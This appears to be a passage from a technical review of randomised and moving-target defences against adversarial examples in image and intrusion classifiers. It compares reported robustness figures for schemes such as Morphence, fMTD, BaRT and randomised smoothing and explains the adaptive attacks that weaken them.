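Training only for diverse gradients gave 56.1% accuracy against the one-step attack and 0% against the stronger one, even at half the perturbation limit. Gradients describe a network only very close to an image. If they change quickly from point to point, two networks can have different gradients at the original image and still misclassify the same nearby image. Adding smoothness removed much of this weakness, but at ε = 0.02 the TRS ensemble still failed on about 84% of images.

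Even these figures may be too high. Yu, Gao and Xu, in *MORA*, found that tests using leading attacks greatly overestimate the robustness of ensembles trained to reduce transfer, and proposed an attack that adjusts how much weight each member receives. The problem extends beyond images to computer-security tasks, where *CARE* (2024) found that an adaptive attack easily defeats a simple ensemble defence. Its own ensemble held up better, but it included adversarial training.

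### Voting among randomly chosen models

A recent variant draws several models for each input and uses their most common answer. In *HybridMTD*, Tahayori, Saad and colleagues (2025) trained ten networks for each of four tasks and drew four at random for every input, which allows 210 combinations. Ties are broken at random. The attacker knows the pool of ten, picks four and makes adversarial examples for those four. The table shows some of the resulting accuracies.

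| Task and attack | One fixed model | One random model | Vote of four random models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, one gradient step | 98.2% | 97.1% | 98.7% |
| Handwritten digits, changes to the most influential pixels | 0.3% | 74.6% | 94.9% |
| Sentiment of tweets, one gradient step | 19.7% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Network intrusions, repeated gradient steps | 18.4% | 54.7% | 99.3% |
| Heartbeat recordings, Carlini–Wagner attack | 52.1% | 50.5% | 68.2% |

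Some of these successes are due to a weak attack. In the first row, the single undefended model loses almost no accuracy, although Tahayori and colleagues note that many other studies report accuracies near zero under the same type of attack. On tweets, where the attack transferred to most of the models in the pool, the vote did worse than random guessing among the three labels.

The figures for network intrusions are hard to reconcile. If a randomly chosen model is right 54.7% of the time, the attack fools 4.5 of the ten models on average. A vote of four would then fail at least 15% of the time, even if no two fooled models ever gave the same wrong answer. The reported failure rate is 0.7%. The two columns probably do not come from the same adversarial examples and random draws.

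Tahayori and colleagues compared their vote with single models but not with a fixed vote of all ten, so their results can't show whether the random selection adds anything. Suppose an attack makes four of the ten models give the same wrong answer. A fixed vote of all ten is always right, by six votes to four. A vote of four random models is wrong whenever it includes three or four of the affected models, and half the time when it includes two, so it is wrong 33% of the time overall. If the attack affects six models, the fixed vote is always wrong and the random one is wrong 67% of the time. Random selection therefore helps when the attack fools most of the models, but hurts when it fools fewer.

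The attacker in these tests targeted only four models because the defence uses four at a time. But any of the ten models in the pool may vote, so an attacker who knows the whole pool would do better to target as many as possible. Tahayori and colleagues leave attacks on more than four models to future work and consider that much knowledge unrealistic. However, research in this field usually assumes that attackers have it, and the white-box attacker in these tests already does.

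Other recent designs change how the pool reaches its answer. *SAGE* (2025), a defence for intrusion detectors, learns to pick a suitable defence for each input instead of drawing one at random. This could avoid sending inputs to unsuitable models, but Dbouk and Shanbhag call it crucial for random pools that the draw does not depend on the input. If it does, an attacker can shape an input so that the system selects the defence the attacker prefers. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) combines the decisions of all its models to detect falsified measurements, and periodically updates the pool.

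## Does replacing the models regularly stop repeated attacks?

Replacing the models regularly limits how long an attacker can study any one pool, but it helps only if attacks built against the old models fail on the new ones. In experiments, anywhere from a small minority to most of these attacks still worked.

### New models made on the device

If every car has the same road-sign classifier, stickers that fool one car will fool all of them. Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, proposed that each car make its own models after it leaves the factory. They called the system fMTD in that paper and DeepMTD in a longer journal version (Song, Yan and Tan, 2021).

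The car starts from the factory model and adds a random number to every weight. It then retrains the altered model on the original training data until accuracy on held-out images stops improving. It repeats this to produce a set of "fork" models, usually 20 in the tests. Retraining each fork took 11 to 18 passes through the training data, compared with 22 to 44 for a model trained from scratch.

All the forks classify each image, and the system uses the most common label. Disagreement among the forks suggests an attack, so the car can then ask the driver to label the sign. The attacker knows the factory model, the training data and the method, but not the random numbers.

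Song and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's attack to make adversarial examples that always fooled the factory model. The same examples fooled a new model trained from scratch only 6.7% of the time on MNIST, 17.3% on CIFAR-10 and 7.2% on a German road-sign dataset. With suitable amounts of noise, the majority vote of 20 forks was right on about 98% of the adversarial examples for CIFAR-10 and for road signs. Forks did worse on MNIST, where models trained from scratch reached nearly 100%.

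With the driver's help, the system defeated nearly all attacks on road signs, but it also raised a false alarm for one in 25 ordinary signs. This result assumes that the driver never makes a mistake, and the driver would also have to answer before the car needs to act.

The attack was a weak test of transfer because Song and colleagues used the smallest perturbation that fooled the factory model. This leaves the image only just across the decision boundary, so a slight shift in the boundary is enough to correct the error. Larger perturbations transferred more often in their measurements. They left attacks designed against fMTD itself to future research.

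An attacker could adapt by choosing adversarial examples that fool many models. If 20 models each had an independent 10% chance of being fooled, about 12% of adversarial examples would fool none of them. When Song and colleagues trained 20 new models, about 49% of the examples fooled none, so the failures were concentrated on certain examples. An attacker could make 20 private forks, try many stickers on them, and use the sticker that fools the most forks.

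The 2019 tests also provide little evidence about renewal over time, because the attacks targeted the factory model and not an earlier set of forks. They are mainly evidence for giving each car different models. Renewal keeps a sticker from fooling the same cars every day, but it spreads the failures across more cars. Suppose a sticker on a sign fools 2% of newly made sets of forks. If cars never renew their forks, the same 2% of cars misread the sign every day. If they renew every night and each new set has an independent 2% chance of failing, 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, of the cars that pass daily will misread the sign at least once in 30 days.

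### The cost of making and running the forks

Making 20 road-sign forks took about 45 minutes on a computing board designed for vehicles and robots. A cheaper board took 51 minutes to make 20 smaller models for recognising sign language. That is too slow to replace the forks between one encounter with an altered road sign and the next.

Running 20 models on every image also takes time, so Song and colleagues added early stopping. The system runs three randomly chosen forks and adds others one at a time until enough agree. Ordinary road signs needed 3 to 4.1 forks on average, depending on the level of agreement required, which cut the running time to 30–40% of what it takes to run all 20 in parallel. With false alarms at 4%, early stopping lowered the proportion of defeated attacks by 2.2 percentage points.

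However, choosing forks at random gives a persistent attacker a new chance with each attempt. Suppose a sticker makes ten of the 20 forks give the same wrong answer. Running all 20 would reveal the disagreement, but three randomly chosen forks would all give the wrong answer 10.5% of the time.

### How Morphence renews its pool

Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Morphence*, designed a similar defence for a service that answers queries. It works as follows:

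1. Make n copies of a trained base model and add random noise to every weight. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, with density exp(−|z|/λ) / 2λ, so a larger λ means larger changes.
2. Retrain each copy on its own version of the training data, in which the images have been shifted, rotated or otherwise transformed. If a copy remains much less accurate than the base model, start it again with a smaller λ.
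3. Adversarially train p of the copies. Leave the others undefended, so that they stay accurate on ordinary images.
4. Run all n models on each input and return the answer of the most confident one.
5. After a set number of queries, Q_max, replace the whole pool with one prepared earlier.

The main tests used ten models per pool and a budget of 1,000 queries. Five of the ten models were adversarially trained in the MNIST tests, and eight or nine in the CIFAR-10 tests.

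More noise generally makes adversarial examples transfer less often between the copies. But above a certain noise level (λ), retraining can no longer restore accuracy, which limits how different the new models can be.

Amich and Eshete argue that randomness prevents the attacker from having a stable target that answers repeated queries in the same way, but this is true only across renewals of the model pool. Within a given pool, Morphence chooses the most confident model rather than a random one, so it always gives the same answer to the same input. Between renewals, it is therefore a fixed model that takes about ten times as much computation to run as one of its members.

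### How small the query budget can be

How small the budget can be depends on how fast the defender can make new pools. Let K be the number of pools in reserve, T_q the time to answer one query and T_n the time to make a new pool. Amich and Eshete require

K · Q_max · T_q > T_n,

so that the reserve lasts until another pool is ready. The smallest suitable budget is about T_n / (K · T_q).

Suppose a service answers 100 queries a second, takes 45 minutes to make a pool and has five in reserve. The formula gives a budget of 2,700 / (5 × 0.01) = 54,000 queries, which lasts nine minutes. At that rate, the service uses up all five pools in the 45 minutes it takes to make one. With only one pool in reserve, the budget must rise to 270,000 queries, or one renewal every 45 minutes. Amich and Eshete accept that the budget has to vary with the reserve. In the long run, the service can't replace pools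 faster than it makes them, so to keep a budget of 1,000 at this rate of traffic, it would have to make a new pool every ten seconds.

An attacker could also flood the service with queries to use up the reserve. Amich and Eshete did not test any of this, because they made all five pools in advance and stopped after 5,000 test images.

### Robustness of the renewed pools

Amich and Eshete tested Morphence with the fast gradient sign method, Carlini and Wagner's attack and three black-box attacks. One, SPSA, sends Morphence many variations of an image to estimate which changes will increase the error. The other two train a substitute model on Morphence's outputs and attack the substitute. Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022) added projected gradient descent in a follow-up, *Morphence-2.0*.

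The table gives the share of images classified correctly. Every attack could change brightness by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the CIFAR-10 pools contained nine adversarially trained models.

| Attack | MNIST: undefended | MNIST: adversarial training | MNIST: Morphence | CIFAR-10: undefended | CIFAR-10: adversarial training | CIFAR-10: Morphence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 97.2% | 99.0% | 83.6% | 75.4% | 82.7% |
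| Fast gradient sign method | 10.0% | 42.4% | 71.4% | 20.0% | 36.6% | 38.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.3% | 4.1% | 58.0% | 10.1% | 14.5% | 10.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 40.9% |
| SPSA | 29.0% | 59.4% | 97.8% | 39.0% | 59.1% | 62.8% |
| Substitute, fast gradient sign | 40.3% | 72.8% | 74.1% | 17.0% | 39.3% | 40.8% |
| Substitute, Carlini–Wagner | 97.0% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 51.4% | 54.7% | 55.0% |

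Morphence was almost as accurate on ordinary images as the undefended model, which is an advantage over adversarial training. Its gains in robustness were uneven. On CIFAR-10, it beat adversarial training by a wide margin only under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Under projected gradient descent it did worse, with accuracy close to that of random guessing among ten classes.

The comparison also overstates Morphence's advantage, because the adversarially trained model was weak. On MNIST, it was trained on examples from both projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack, yet it classified only 4.1% of images correctly under the first and 0% under the second. This may be because Amich and Eshete made the training examples with a limit of 0.5 on the change to each pixel, which is enough to turn any image a uniform grey. The attack limit of 0.3 is also very large for CIFAR-10. It allows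 changes of about 77 brightness levels out of 255, whereas most tests on these photographs allow 8.

The attacks described as white-box targeted the base model, not the pool that answered the queries. The results for the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and Carlini–Wagner therefore measure how well attacks transfer from the base model to its altered copies. Carlini–Wagner examples transfer poorly because the attack keeps the perturbation as small as possible. Even a pool of four models with no adversarial training classified about 91% of these examples correctly on MNIST and 42% on CIFAR-10. The same MNIST pool classified only about 18% of fast gradient sign examples correctly, so most of Morphence's robustness to that attack probably comes from adversarial training.

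### Reusing attacks on later pools

To test the effect of replacing the models, Amich and Eshete ran the SPSA attack against the first pool of models, then tried the resulting adversarial examples on four later pools. On MNIST, about 87% of the examples that had fooled the first pool failed against later ones, but on CIFAR-10 only about 21% did.

Transfer between models explains most of this difference. In a separate test without adversarial training, Amich and Eshete measured how often an example that fooled one model in a pool also fooled another:

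| Training data for the copies | MNIST, SPSA | CIFAR-10, SPSA | MNIST, fast gradient sign | CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same images for every copy | 52% | 84% | 88% | 95% |
| Different transformations for each copy | 40% | 78% | 80% | 86% |

The transformations reduced transfer by only 6 to 12 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, an SPSA example was about as likely to work on a later pool (79%) as on another model in the same pool (78%), although the settings differed. The similarity makes sense because a new pool comes from the same base model and original images. It gets new noise and transformations but keeps many of the same weaknesses.

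Some of the attacks that still worked after the models were replaced may have been ordinary mistakes. Morphence mislabelled about 17% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 37% of images attacked with SPSA. If the renewal test counted images that the first pool already got wrong, nearly half of the successful attacks needed no perturbation, and later pools probably repeated many of those mistakes. The MNIST result may be based on very few examples, since SPSA fooled Morphence on only about 2% of digits.

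Even on MNIST, where 87% of saved inputs fail against the new pool, an attacker who has saved many successful inputs needs only about eight tries on average to find one that still works. The attacker can then reuse it until the next renewal, so 1,000 queries could produce more than 990 errors. On CIFAR-10, the search takes fewer than two tries on average.

Renewing the pool may be more useful against an attack still in progress. The experiment assigned 1,000 test images to each pool, so the budget apparently didn't count the many queries SPSA makes for each image. If it had counted them, the pool might have changed during an attack and made the attacker's estimates less accurate. The results could understate this benefit.

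### What a full white-box test would need

A white-box attacker should know every model in the current pool and the rule for choosing among them. Let pᵢ(c | x) be model i's confidence that image x belongs to class c, and let y be the true class. Morphence gives a wrong answer when

max over i and c ≠ y of pᵢ(c | x + δ) > max over i of pᵢ(y | x + δ).

The attacker therefore needs only one model to be more confident in a wrong label than any model is in the right one, whereas defeating a majority vote would require fooling several models. The undefended models are the obvious targets, and Amich and colleagues later found that nearly all CIFAR-10 images attacked with projected gradient descent were assigned to them.

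A proper test of how robust a pool is between renewals would use gradients to increase the left side of the inequality relative to the right. It would do this for each model and each wrong class, from several starting points.

Testing renewal itself requires a different attacker, who has the base model, the training data and the code but not the random numbers. This attacker could make 20 pools of their own, search for perturbations that fool most of them, and test these on newly made pools. Amich and Eshete argue that random noise prevents an attacker from reproducing the exact pool, but the attacker doesn't need to if the same perturbation works on most pools.

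The experimenters could also give the attacker one complete pool and measure how many of the resulting attacks work on each later pool. This would show how quickly white-box knowledge goes out of date, as Goodfellow hoped it would with a changing model.

### Sending suspicious inputs to stronger models

Morphence-2.0 tries to fix the problem of confident but undefended models by measuring how far each input lies from the training data, using a distance that accounts for how much the data vary in each direction. If the distance is above a threshold, it uses the prediction of the most confident adversarially trained model. Otherwise, it uses the prediction of the most confident undefended model.

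Amich and colleagues set the threshold so that either 95% or 90% of a sample of unaltered images fell below it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under projected gradient descent rose from 10.3% to 28.2% with the 95% setting and to 52.0% with the 90% setting. The lower threshold also sent more unaltered images to the adversarially trained models, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83.3% to 79.4%. Reusing attacks on later pools gave the same results as before.

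The new design was only slightly more accurate than the original on Carlini–Wagner examples, at about 45% compared with 41% on CIFAR-10. These examples have small perturbations, so they are probably harder for the detector to distinguish from ordinary images.

An adaptive attacker could exploit this by searching for a perturbation that fools an undefended model and keeps the distance below the threshold. The CIFAR-10 pools contained only one undefended model, so an attacker who got past the detector would have only that one weak model to fool. The tests did not include this attack, and the white-box attacker again knew only the base model.

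### Changing more than the model

*Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* adapts Morphence's method to detect falsified sensor readings. In a simplified model, operators estimate the grid's state, θ, from readings z that should be close to Hθ, where the matrix H depends on the electrical properties of the power lines. An attacker who knows H can add Hc to the readings, which shifts the estimate by c without triggering the usual consistency check. A neural network can detect many of these attacks, so the attacker adds a further perturbation to fool it.

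The defence makes altered copies of the model, trains them on false readings of different sizes and takes a majority vote among them. In simulations, it detected up to 94.2% of the adversarial attacks. When the operator also changed the reactance of some power lines, which affects how power flows through them, the defence detected more than 99% of attacks with fewer models.

Changing the reactance of a grid's power lines alters the measurement matrix H and therefore the correct readings, so false readings designed for the old grid no longer fit the new one. This can expose an old attack even if it would have transferred between neural networks. Replacing an image classifier doesn't change its inputs in this way, because a stop sign looks the same whichever model is in use.

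The operator plans each change in advance and can prepare the next pool while the current one is running. According to earlier work that the paper cites, changes a few hours apart should be frequent enough, so renewal doesn't depend on how many queries an attacker sends. However, the grid no longer runs at its cheapest setting. In the combined defence, the attacker knows the old grid settings and the old base model but not their replacements, so the protection lasts only until they have collected enough readings to work out the new settings.

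## Can attackers average out random changes?

When a defence makes a fresh random change to every input, or to the network that processes it, the natural target is the classifier's average behaviour. Attackers who know the model have usually been able to exploit this average. Averaging is harder for attackers who can only send queries, because each extra sample requires another query.

### Random changes to images and networks

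Random resizing and padding, a defence from 2018, stretches each 299-by-299-pixel image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels on each side, then places it at a random position in a blank 331-by-331 square. This allows 12,528 versions of the same image. The defence is meant to spoil a perturbation's effect by moving and stretching it.

Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off neurons in each layer, with odds that depend on how active each neuron is, and scales up the others to compensate.

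The Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) followed in 2019. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes how it applies a random set of image transformations in a random order, each with random settings. The transformations include JPEG compression, swirling, zooming, added noise and colour changes. Choosing five out of 25 in order gives about 6.4 million sequences, before counting the settings. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that such uncertainty turns a white box partly into a black box, since the attacker knows the network but not how the image will be transformed before reaching it.

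### Expectation over transformation

The standard attack on these defences is expectation over transformation. Let r stand for the defence's random draws and f_r for the classifier that results from them. The attacker looks for the perturbation with the highest expected loss:

max over δ of E_r[ L(f_r(x + δ), y) ].

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. An attacker with a copy of the model can therefore make n draws of their own and compute

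∇ₓ E_r[ L(f_r(x), y) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f_rᵢ(x), y).

The attacker then uses this estimate in place of the ordinary gradient in each step of projected gradient descent. The attacker needs to know how the defence chooses its random changes, but not which change it will use on the final image.

If one gradient sample has standard deviation σ, the average of n independent samples has standard deviation σ/√n. Cutting the noise to a tenth therefore takes 100 samples. Suppose the true gradient for a pixel is 1, but single samples are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 5:

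| Samples averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of moving the pixel the right way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 74% |
| 30 | 0.9 | 86% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 98% |

Even a single sample is slightly better than a coin toss, and an attack on thousands of pixels can make progress with that.

*Stochastic Security* (2020) reports that attackers typically use 10 to 30 samples. It argues that a fair test should target the averaged classifier, which is deterministic even though each answer is random, and use enough samples to estimate it accurately.

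### The first defences to fall

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven seemed robust mainly because their gradients were missing, wrong or random, which made adversarial examples hard to find but did not remove them. The paper's new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

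Stochastic activation pruning was originally tested against an attack that took one gradient step, using one random draw. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step. On CIFAR-10, their attack cut accuracy to 9% when each pixel could change by up to ε = 0.015 (about 4 brightness levels), and to 0% at ε = 0.031 (about 8 levels).

The inventors' strongest attack on random resizing and padding optimised a perturbation against a small fixed set of patterns and left accuracy at 32.8%. They thought attacking many more patterns was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues instead drew new patterns at every step, so the perturbation could not specialise in a few of them, and accuracy fell to 0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the classifier ten times out of ten, so success did not depend on a lucky draw.

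Tramèr and colleagues found the same weakness in two later defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. One of them, Mixup Inference, blends each image with randomly chosen other images in a 60:40 ratio and averages the network's scores over up to 15 blends. Its inventors had tested it by running several separate attacks, each of which handled the randomness poorly, and averaging the resulting perturbations. Averaging the gradients at every step worked much better, reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 57% to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

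ME-Net discards random pixels and reconstructs them from the rest. The reconstruction has no usable gradient, so attackers run it normally but treat it as leaving the image unchanged when they compute the gradient. This is a simple form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Against BPDA alone, ME-Net's accuracy was 35%, or 50% when ME-Net was combined with adversarial training. Averaging 40 gradients per step lowered these figures to 15% and 32%. Adversarial training alone gave the same network design more than 40%, so adding ME-Net had made it less robust, probably because the combined model had been trained on adversarial examples from the weaker attack.

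Attackers may not need to average within each step. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated several of these attacks with one random draw per step. Against random resizing, 200 gradient computations per image were enough for a 100% success rate; the original attack had used 30,000. Against activation pruning, 500 computations worked as well as the original attack's 5,000.

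This is possible because the noise averages out as small steps add up. In the example above, 100 steps with one sample each would leave roughly 95% of such pixels shifted in the right direction, about the same as ten steps with ten samples each. Averaging several samples at each step helped only against stronger noise. When the defence added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the attack succeeded on 40.3% of images with 100 steps of ten samples each and on 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one sample each.

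### The Barrage of Random Transforms

BaRT lasted longer, with three years passing before someone broke it. Its inventors had reported robust accuracy 24 times that of adversarial training. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) first showed that the original test had used poor gradients. Some of the transformations had no usable gradient, so the inventors had trained small neural networks to imitate them. Each output pixel of these networks could depend only on input pixels up to about 11 places away, but cropping an image 224 pixels wide can move a pixel much further.

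Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using only transformations with exact gradients. An attack that used those gradients left 26.1% accuracy, and one that treated the transformations as if they did nothing left 41.3%. An attack through the imitation networks was the weakest of the three, leaving 65.3%.

They then made the defence as strong as they could by automatically tuning the strength and frequency of its transformations, and attacked that version. The table gives its accuracy with ε = 8 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 16 on Imagenette.

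| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack, averaging ten draws | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Standard expectation over transformation | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| New attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

The standard attack computes a loss for each transformed copy and averages the losses, but the defence averages its scores over the copies before it picks a label. Like the defence, the new attack averages the network's raw scores first. It then increases the gap between the highest wrong score and the right one. The resulting gradients vary less from one random draw to the next. Momentum, which carries part of each earlier step into the next, reduces the noise further, and the attack also gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections. On Imagenette, accuracy under attack was 51% without momentum and 23% with momentum alone.

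AutoAttack did badly because it usually stops at the classifier's first error. This is efficient against a fixed classifier, but a random classifier's error may be due to a single lucky draw.

On CIFAR-10, random transformations provided some real robustness, since an ordinary network scored 0% under attack. But adversarial training without randomness reached 45–47% on CIFAR-10 and 33–37% on Imagenette, while combining the two gave only 41.3% on CIFAR-10 and 8.7% on Imagenette. Sitawarin and colleagues generated their training examples with 50 attack steps, but their attack needed more than 1,000 before accuracy levelled off, so the network had probably trained on weak examples.

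### Robustness that comes from errors

A network that has never seen swirled or noisy images makes many mistakes on them, so defenders usually retrain it on images altered by the defence. Gao and colleagues showed that this retraining removes much of the protection. If a network learned to ignore the random changes completely, it would behave as though the defence were absent, and attacks would work as well as they do on an undefended network.

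They illustrate this with a classifier whose input is a single number x. One class is centred on −1 and the other on +1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the best rule is to classify by the sign of x. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. This moves the centre of one class onto the decision boundary, so accuracy falls. Retraining moves the boundary to 1, which corrects the shift but not the added spread. A majority vote over many draws then cancels the added spread as well. The table gives the results of their formulas for σ = 1 and an attacker who can move x by 0.5.

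| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift, not retrained | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, with a large vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where the untrained defence looks best but loses its advantage as accuracy recovers. The middle column shows robust accuracy as usually defined, and by that measure the untrained defence is the worst of the four. It loses a smaller share of its correct answers only because it already got so many of the vulnerable inputs wrong before the attack.

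Experiments on Imagenette showed the same pattern. With up to six of BaRT's transformations, retraining brought accuracy on ordinary images back above 90% and raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With strong Gaussian noise, attackers found it almost impossible to force a particular wrong answer before retraining and much easier afterwards.

To avoid this trade-off, Gao and colleagues suggest designing the randomness so that fooling the model under one draw does not help an attacker fool it under another. Yang and Chen (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, had tried something similar with spam filters. Their filter keeps a pool of decision trees and draws a random subset for each e-mail. When they trained 100 trees in the usual way on data with 57 features, nine of the features appeared in at least 80 trees. A spammer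 could fool most random subsets by altering those nine, without needing any gradients. Yang and Chen therefore gave such features less weight during training, so that the trees would rely on a wider range of features.

### Attackers who do not know about the noise

*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) uses a security game, a method from cryptography, to define when a random defence is effective. The attacker receives a set of natural images, a perturbation limit and as much of the classifier's code as the assumed level of knowledge allows. They may query the classifier freely before submitting up to N altered images. The classifier makes a fresh random draw for each image, and the attacker's score is the share classified as the wrong label the attacker wanted. A defence is effective if it greatly lowers this score or if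 the attacker needs much larger perturbations to reach the same score.

The attacker may submit only one altered version of each original. Sharad and colleagues added this rule to stop attackers from inflating their score with trivial copies of one success, but it also rules out persistent attackers.

They tested the game with a defence that adds random noise to every pixel and then reduces the number of colours. When the attacker knew the network but not the defence, adding noise to colour reduction raised average accuracy on ImageNet across nine types of attack from 30.6% to 68.0%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 69.4% to 63.0%. Noise alone did about as well against the attacks, at 67.8%. On MNIST, adding noise to a similar defence slightly lowered accuracy under attack, from 62.7% to 61.0%.

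Attackers who knew the whole defence still beat it, but they needed more steps. Without randomness, fewer than 20 steps raised the network's confidence in the attacker's chosen label to 0.8. Reaching 0.6 took about 45 steps when the noise changed each pixel by up to 0.1, and about 140 when it changed each pixel by up to 0.2. Sharad and colleagues suggest that this might be enough where attackers have to work in real time. Athalye and colleagues reject such reasoning, arguing that a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. They are clearly right about altered road signs and malware, which attackers prepare in advance. But the attacks on stronger noise also needed larger perturbations, and extra computing time does not make those less visible.

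### Attackers who can only send queries

A black-box attacker has to estimate the gradient by comparing outputs, and a little noise can drown the difference between them. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied a defence that adds Gaussian noise of size ν to each query. The attacker moves the image a small distance μ in a random direction u and compares the scores before and after, so the estimate becomes

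g = [ f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂) ] / μ · u,

where v₁ and v₂ are the defender's random draws. If the score changes roughly in proportion to small movements, the attacker's movement changes it by an amount proportional to μ, and the noise changes the difference by an amount proportional to √2 · ν. With μ = 0.001 and ν = 0.02, the noise is typically 28 times as large as the signal. To make them equal by repeating the same comparison, the attacker would have to average 800 repeats.

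The attacker can also take larger steps. In the proof by Qin and colleagues, the upper limit on the number of queries grows in proportion to

(ν/μ + √2/2)².

This limit is about 860 times as high as it is without noise when ν is 20 times μ, but only 15 times as high when ν is twice μ. In their tests, noise of 0.01 hardly ever stopped a common gradient-estimating attack called NES once the attacker's steps were also 0.01. They criticise earlier work for overlooking this and overestimating the protection from small amounts of noise. Their example is *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021), which found that small noise defeated most of eight query attacks with almost no loss of accuracy.

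Larger steps have a drawback too, because the score no longer changes linearly over them. When attackers on ImageNet raised the step size μ from 0.01 to 0.05, the failure rates of two attacks rose from about 5% to 23% and 26%.

The next table shows CIFAR-10 results after Qin and colleagues tuned each attack's step size and averaging. Each cell gives the average number of queries in successful attacks, then the share of attacks that failed. The noise level was 0.02 when used alone and 0.05 when combined with adversarial training.

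| | No defence | Random noise | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 96.6% | 93.6% | 89.5% | 87.4% |
| NES | 466; 1% | 843; 5% | 822; 81% | 2,499; 84% |
| Square attack | 137; 2% | 762; 12% | 1,135; 50% | 1,171; 73% |
| SimBA | 457; 4% | 2,113; 55% | 1,523; 64% | 1,787; 91% |

The Square attack and SimBA try random changes to the input and keep those that help, instead of estimating a gradient. Noise can therefore make them keep a bad change or discard a good one. Noise alone multiplied the number of queries by about two to six, but 88% of Square attacks still succeeded. It was more useful when combined with adversarial training, where it cut the Square attack's success rate from 50% to 27%.

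Averaging the answers to repeated queries helped some attacks much more than others. With a fixed budget of 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10, averaging ten answers cut the Square attack's failure rate from 30% to 12%, but cut that of NES only from 48% to 44%. On ImageNet, averaging slightly raised the failure rate for NES, from 76% to 78%, because it left fewer queries for changing the image. When the budget grew with the number of answers averaged, the failure rate for NES on CIFAR-10 fell to 34%, but successful attacks took four times as many queries.

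Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has a limited effect. That seems too favourable to the defence, given how much averaging helped the Square attack. In these tests, they also kept the steps for NES at 0.001, a twentieth of the noise. With tuned steps, NES failed only 5% of the time.

Defenders can also add noise to a network's hidden layers. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) choose which layers to add it to by how strongly the attacker's objective depends on them. The defence works on any trained model and resists attackers who see scores as well as those who see only labels.

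These noise defences aren't designed to stop transfer attacks, which Qin and colleagues left to future work. Gao and colleagues say that a black-box attacker may be able to infer which transformations a defence uses and average over them on a private copy, unless the set of transformations changes over time.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also adds noise, but its output is not meant to be unpredictable, because the defender averages out the noise by taking a majority vote over predictions for noisy copies of an image. This makes smoothing a poor way to confuse attackers who query the model, and Qin and colleagues point out that the vote can even give these attackers a more accurate gradient estimate.

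What the defender gains is a certificate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard version in 2019. If noisy copies of an image get a certain label with probability p > ½, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, no perturbation of overall size below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the majority label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, the certified size is 0.13 for p = 60%, 0.64 for p = 90% and 1.16 for p = 99%. The guarantee covers attackers who know the network and the distribution of the noise, because it concerns the average answer itself. In practice the defender has to estimate p from a finite number of copies, which leaves a small chance of error.

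The certified sizes are modest. Under the usual per-pixel limit, an attacker can change all 3,072 brightness values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels each, which is a perturbation of overall size 1.74. Certifying an image against that with σ = 0.5 would require the model to label about 99.97% of noisy copies correctly.

A certificate also doesn't cover larger changes that people would not notice. Sharad and colleagues cite an attack that makes such changes and obtains certificates for the wrong label. Smoothing is also subject to the trade-off that Gao and colleagues describe, because it needs a network trained to cope with noise. But they treat smoothing as a separate case because its purpose is to certify how stable an answer is.

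### Cleaning images with diffusion models

DiffPure is the best-known defence of this type. Liu and Wei recount that its inventors reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack and approximate gradients. Two later teams computed full gradients, averaged them over random draws and got 46.84% and 45.83%. Sitawarin and colleagues measured similar accuracy for adversarial training, though with different networks. A third team also gave the attacker the random draws, and accuracy fell to 16.8%.

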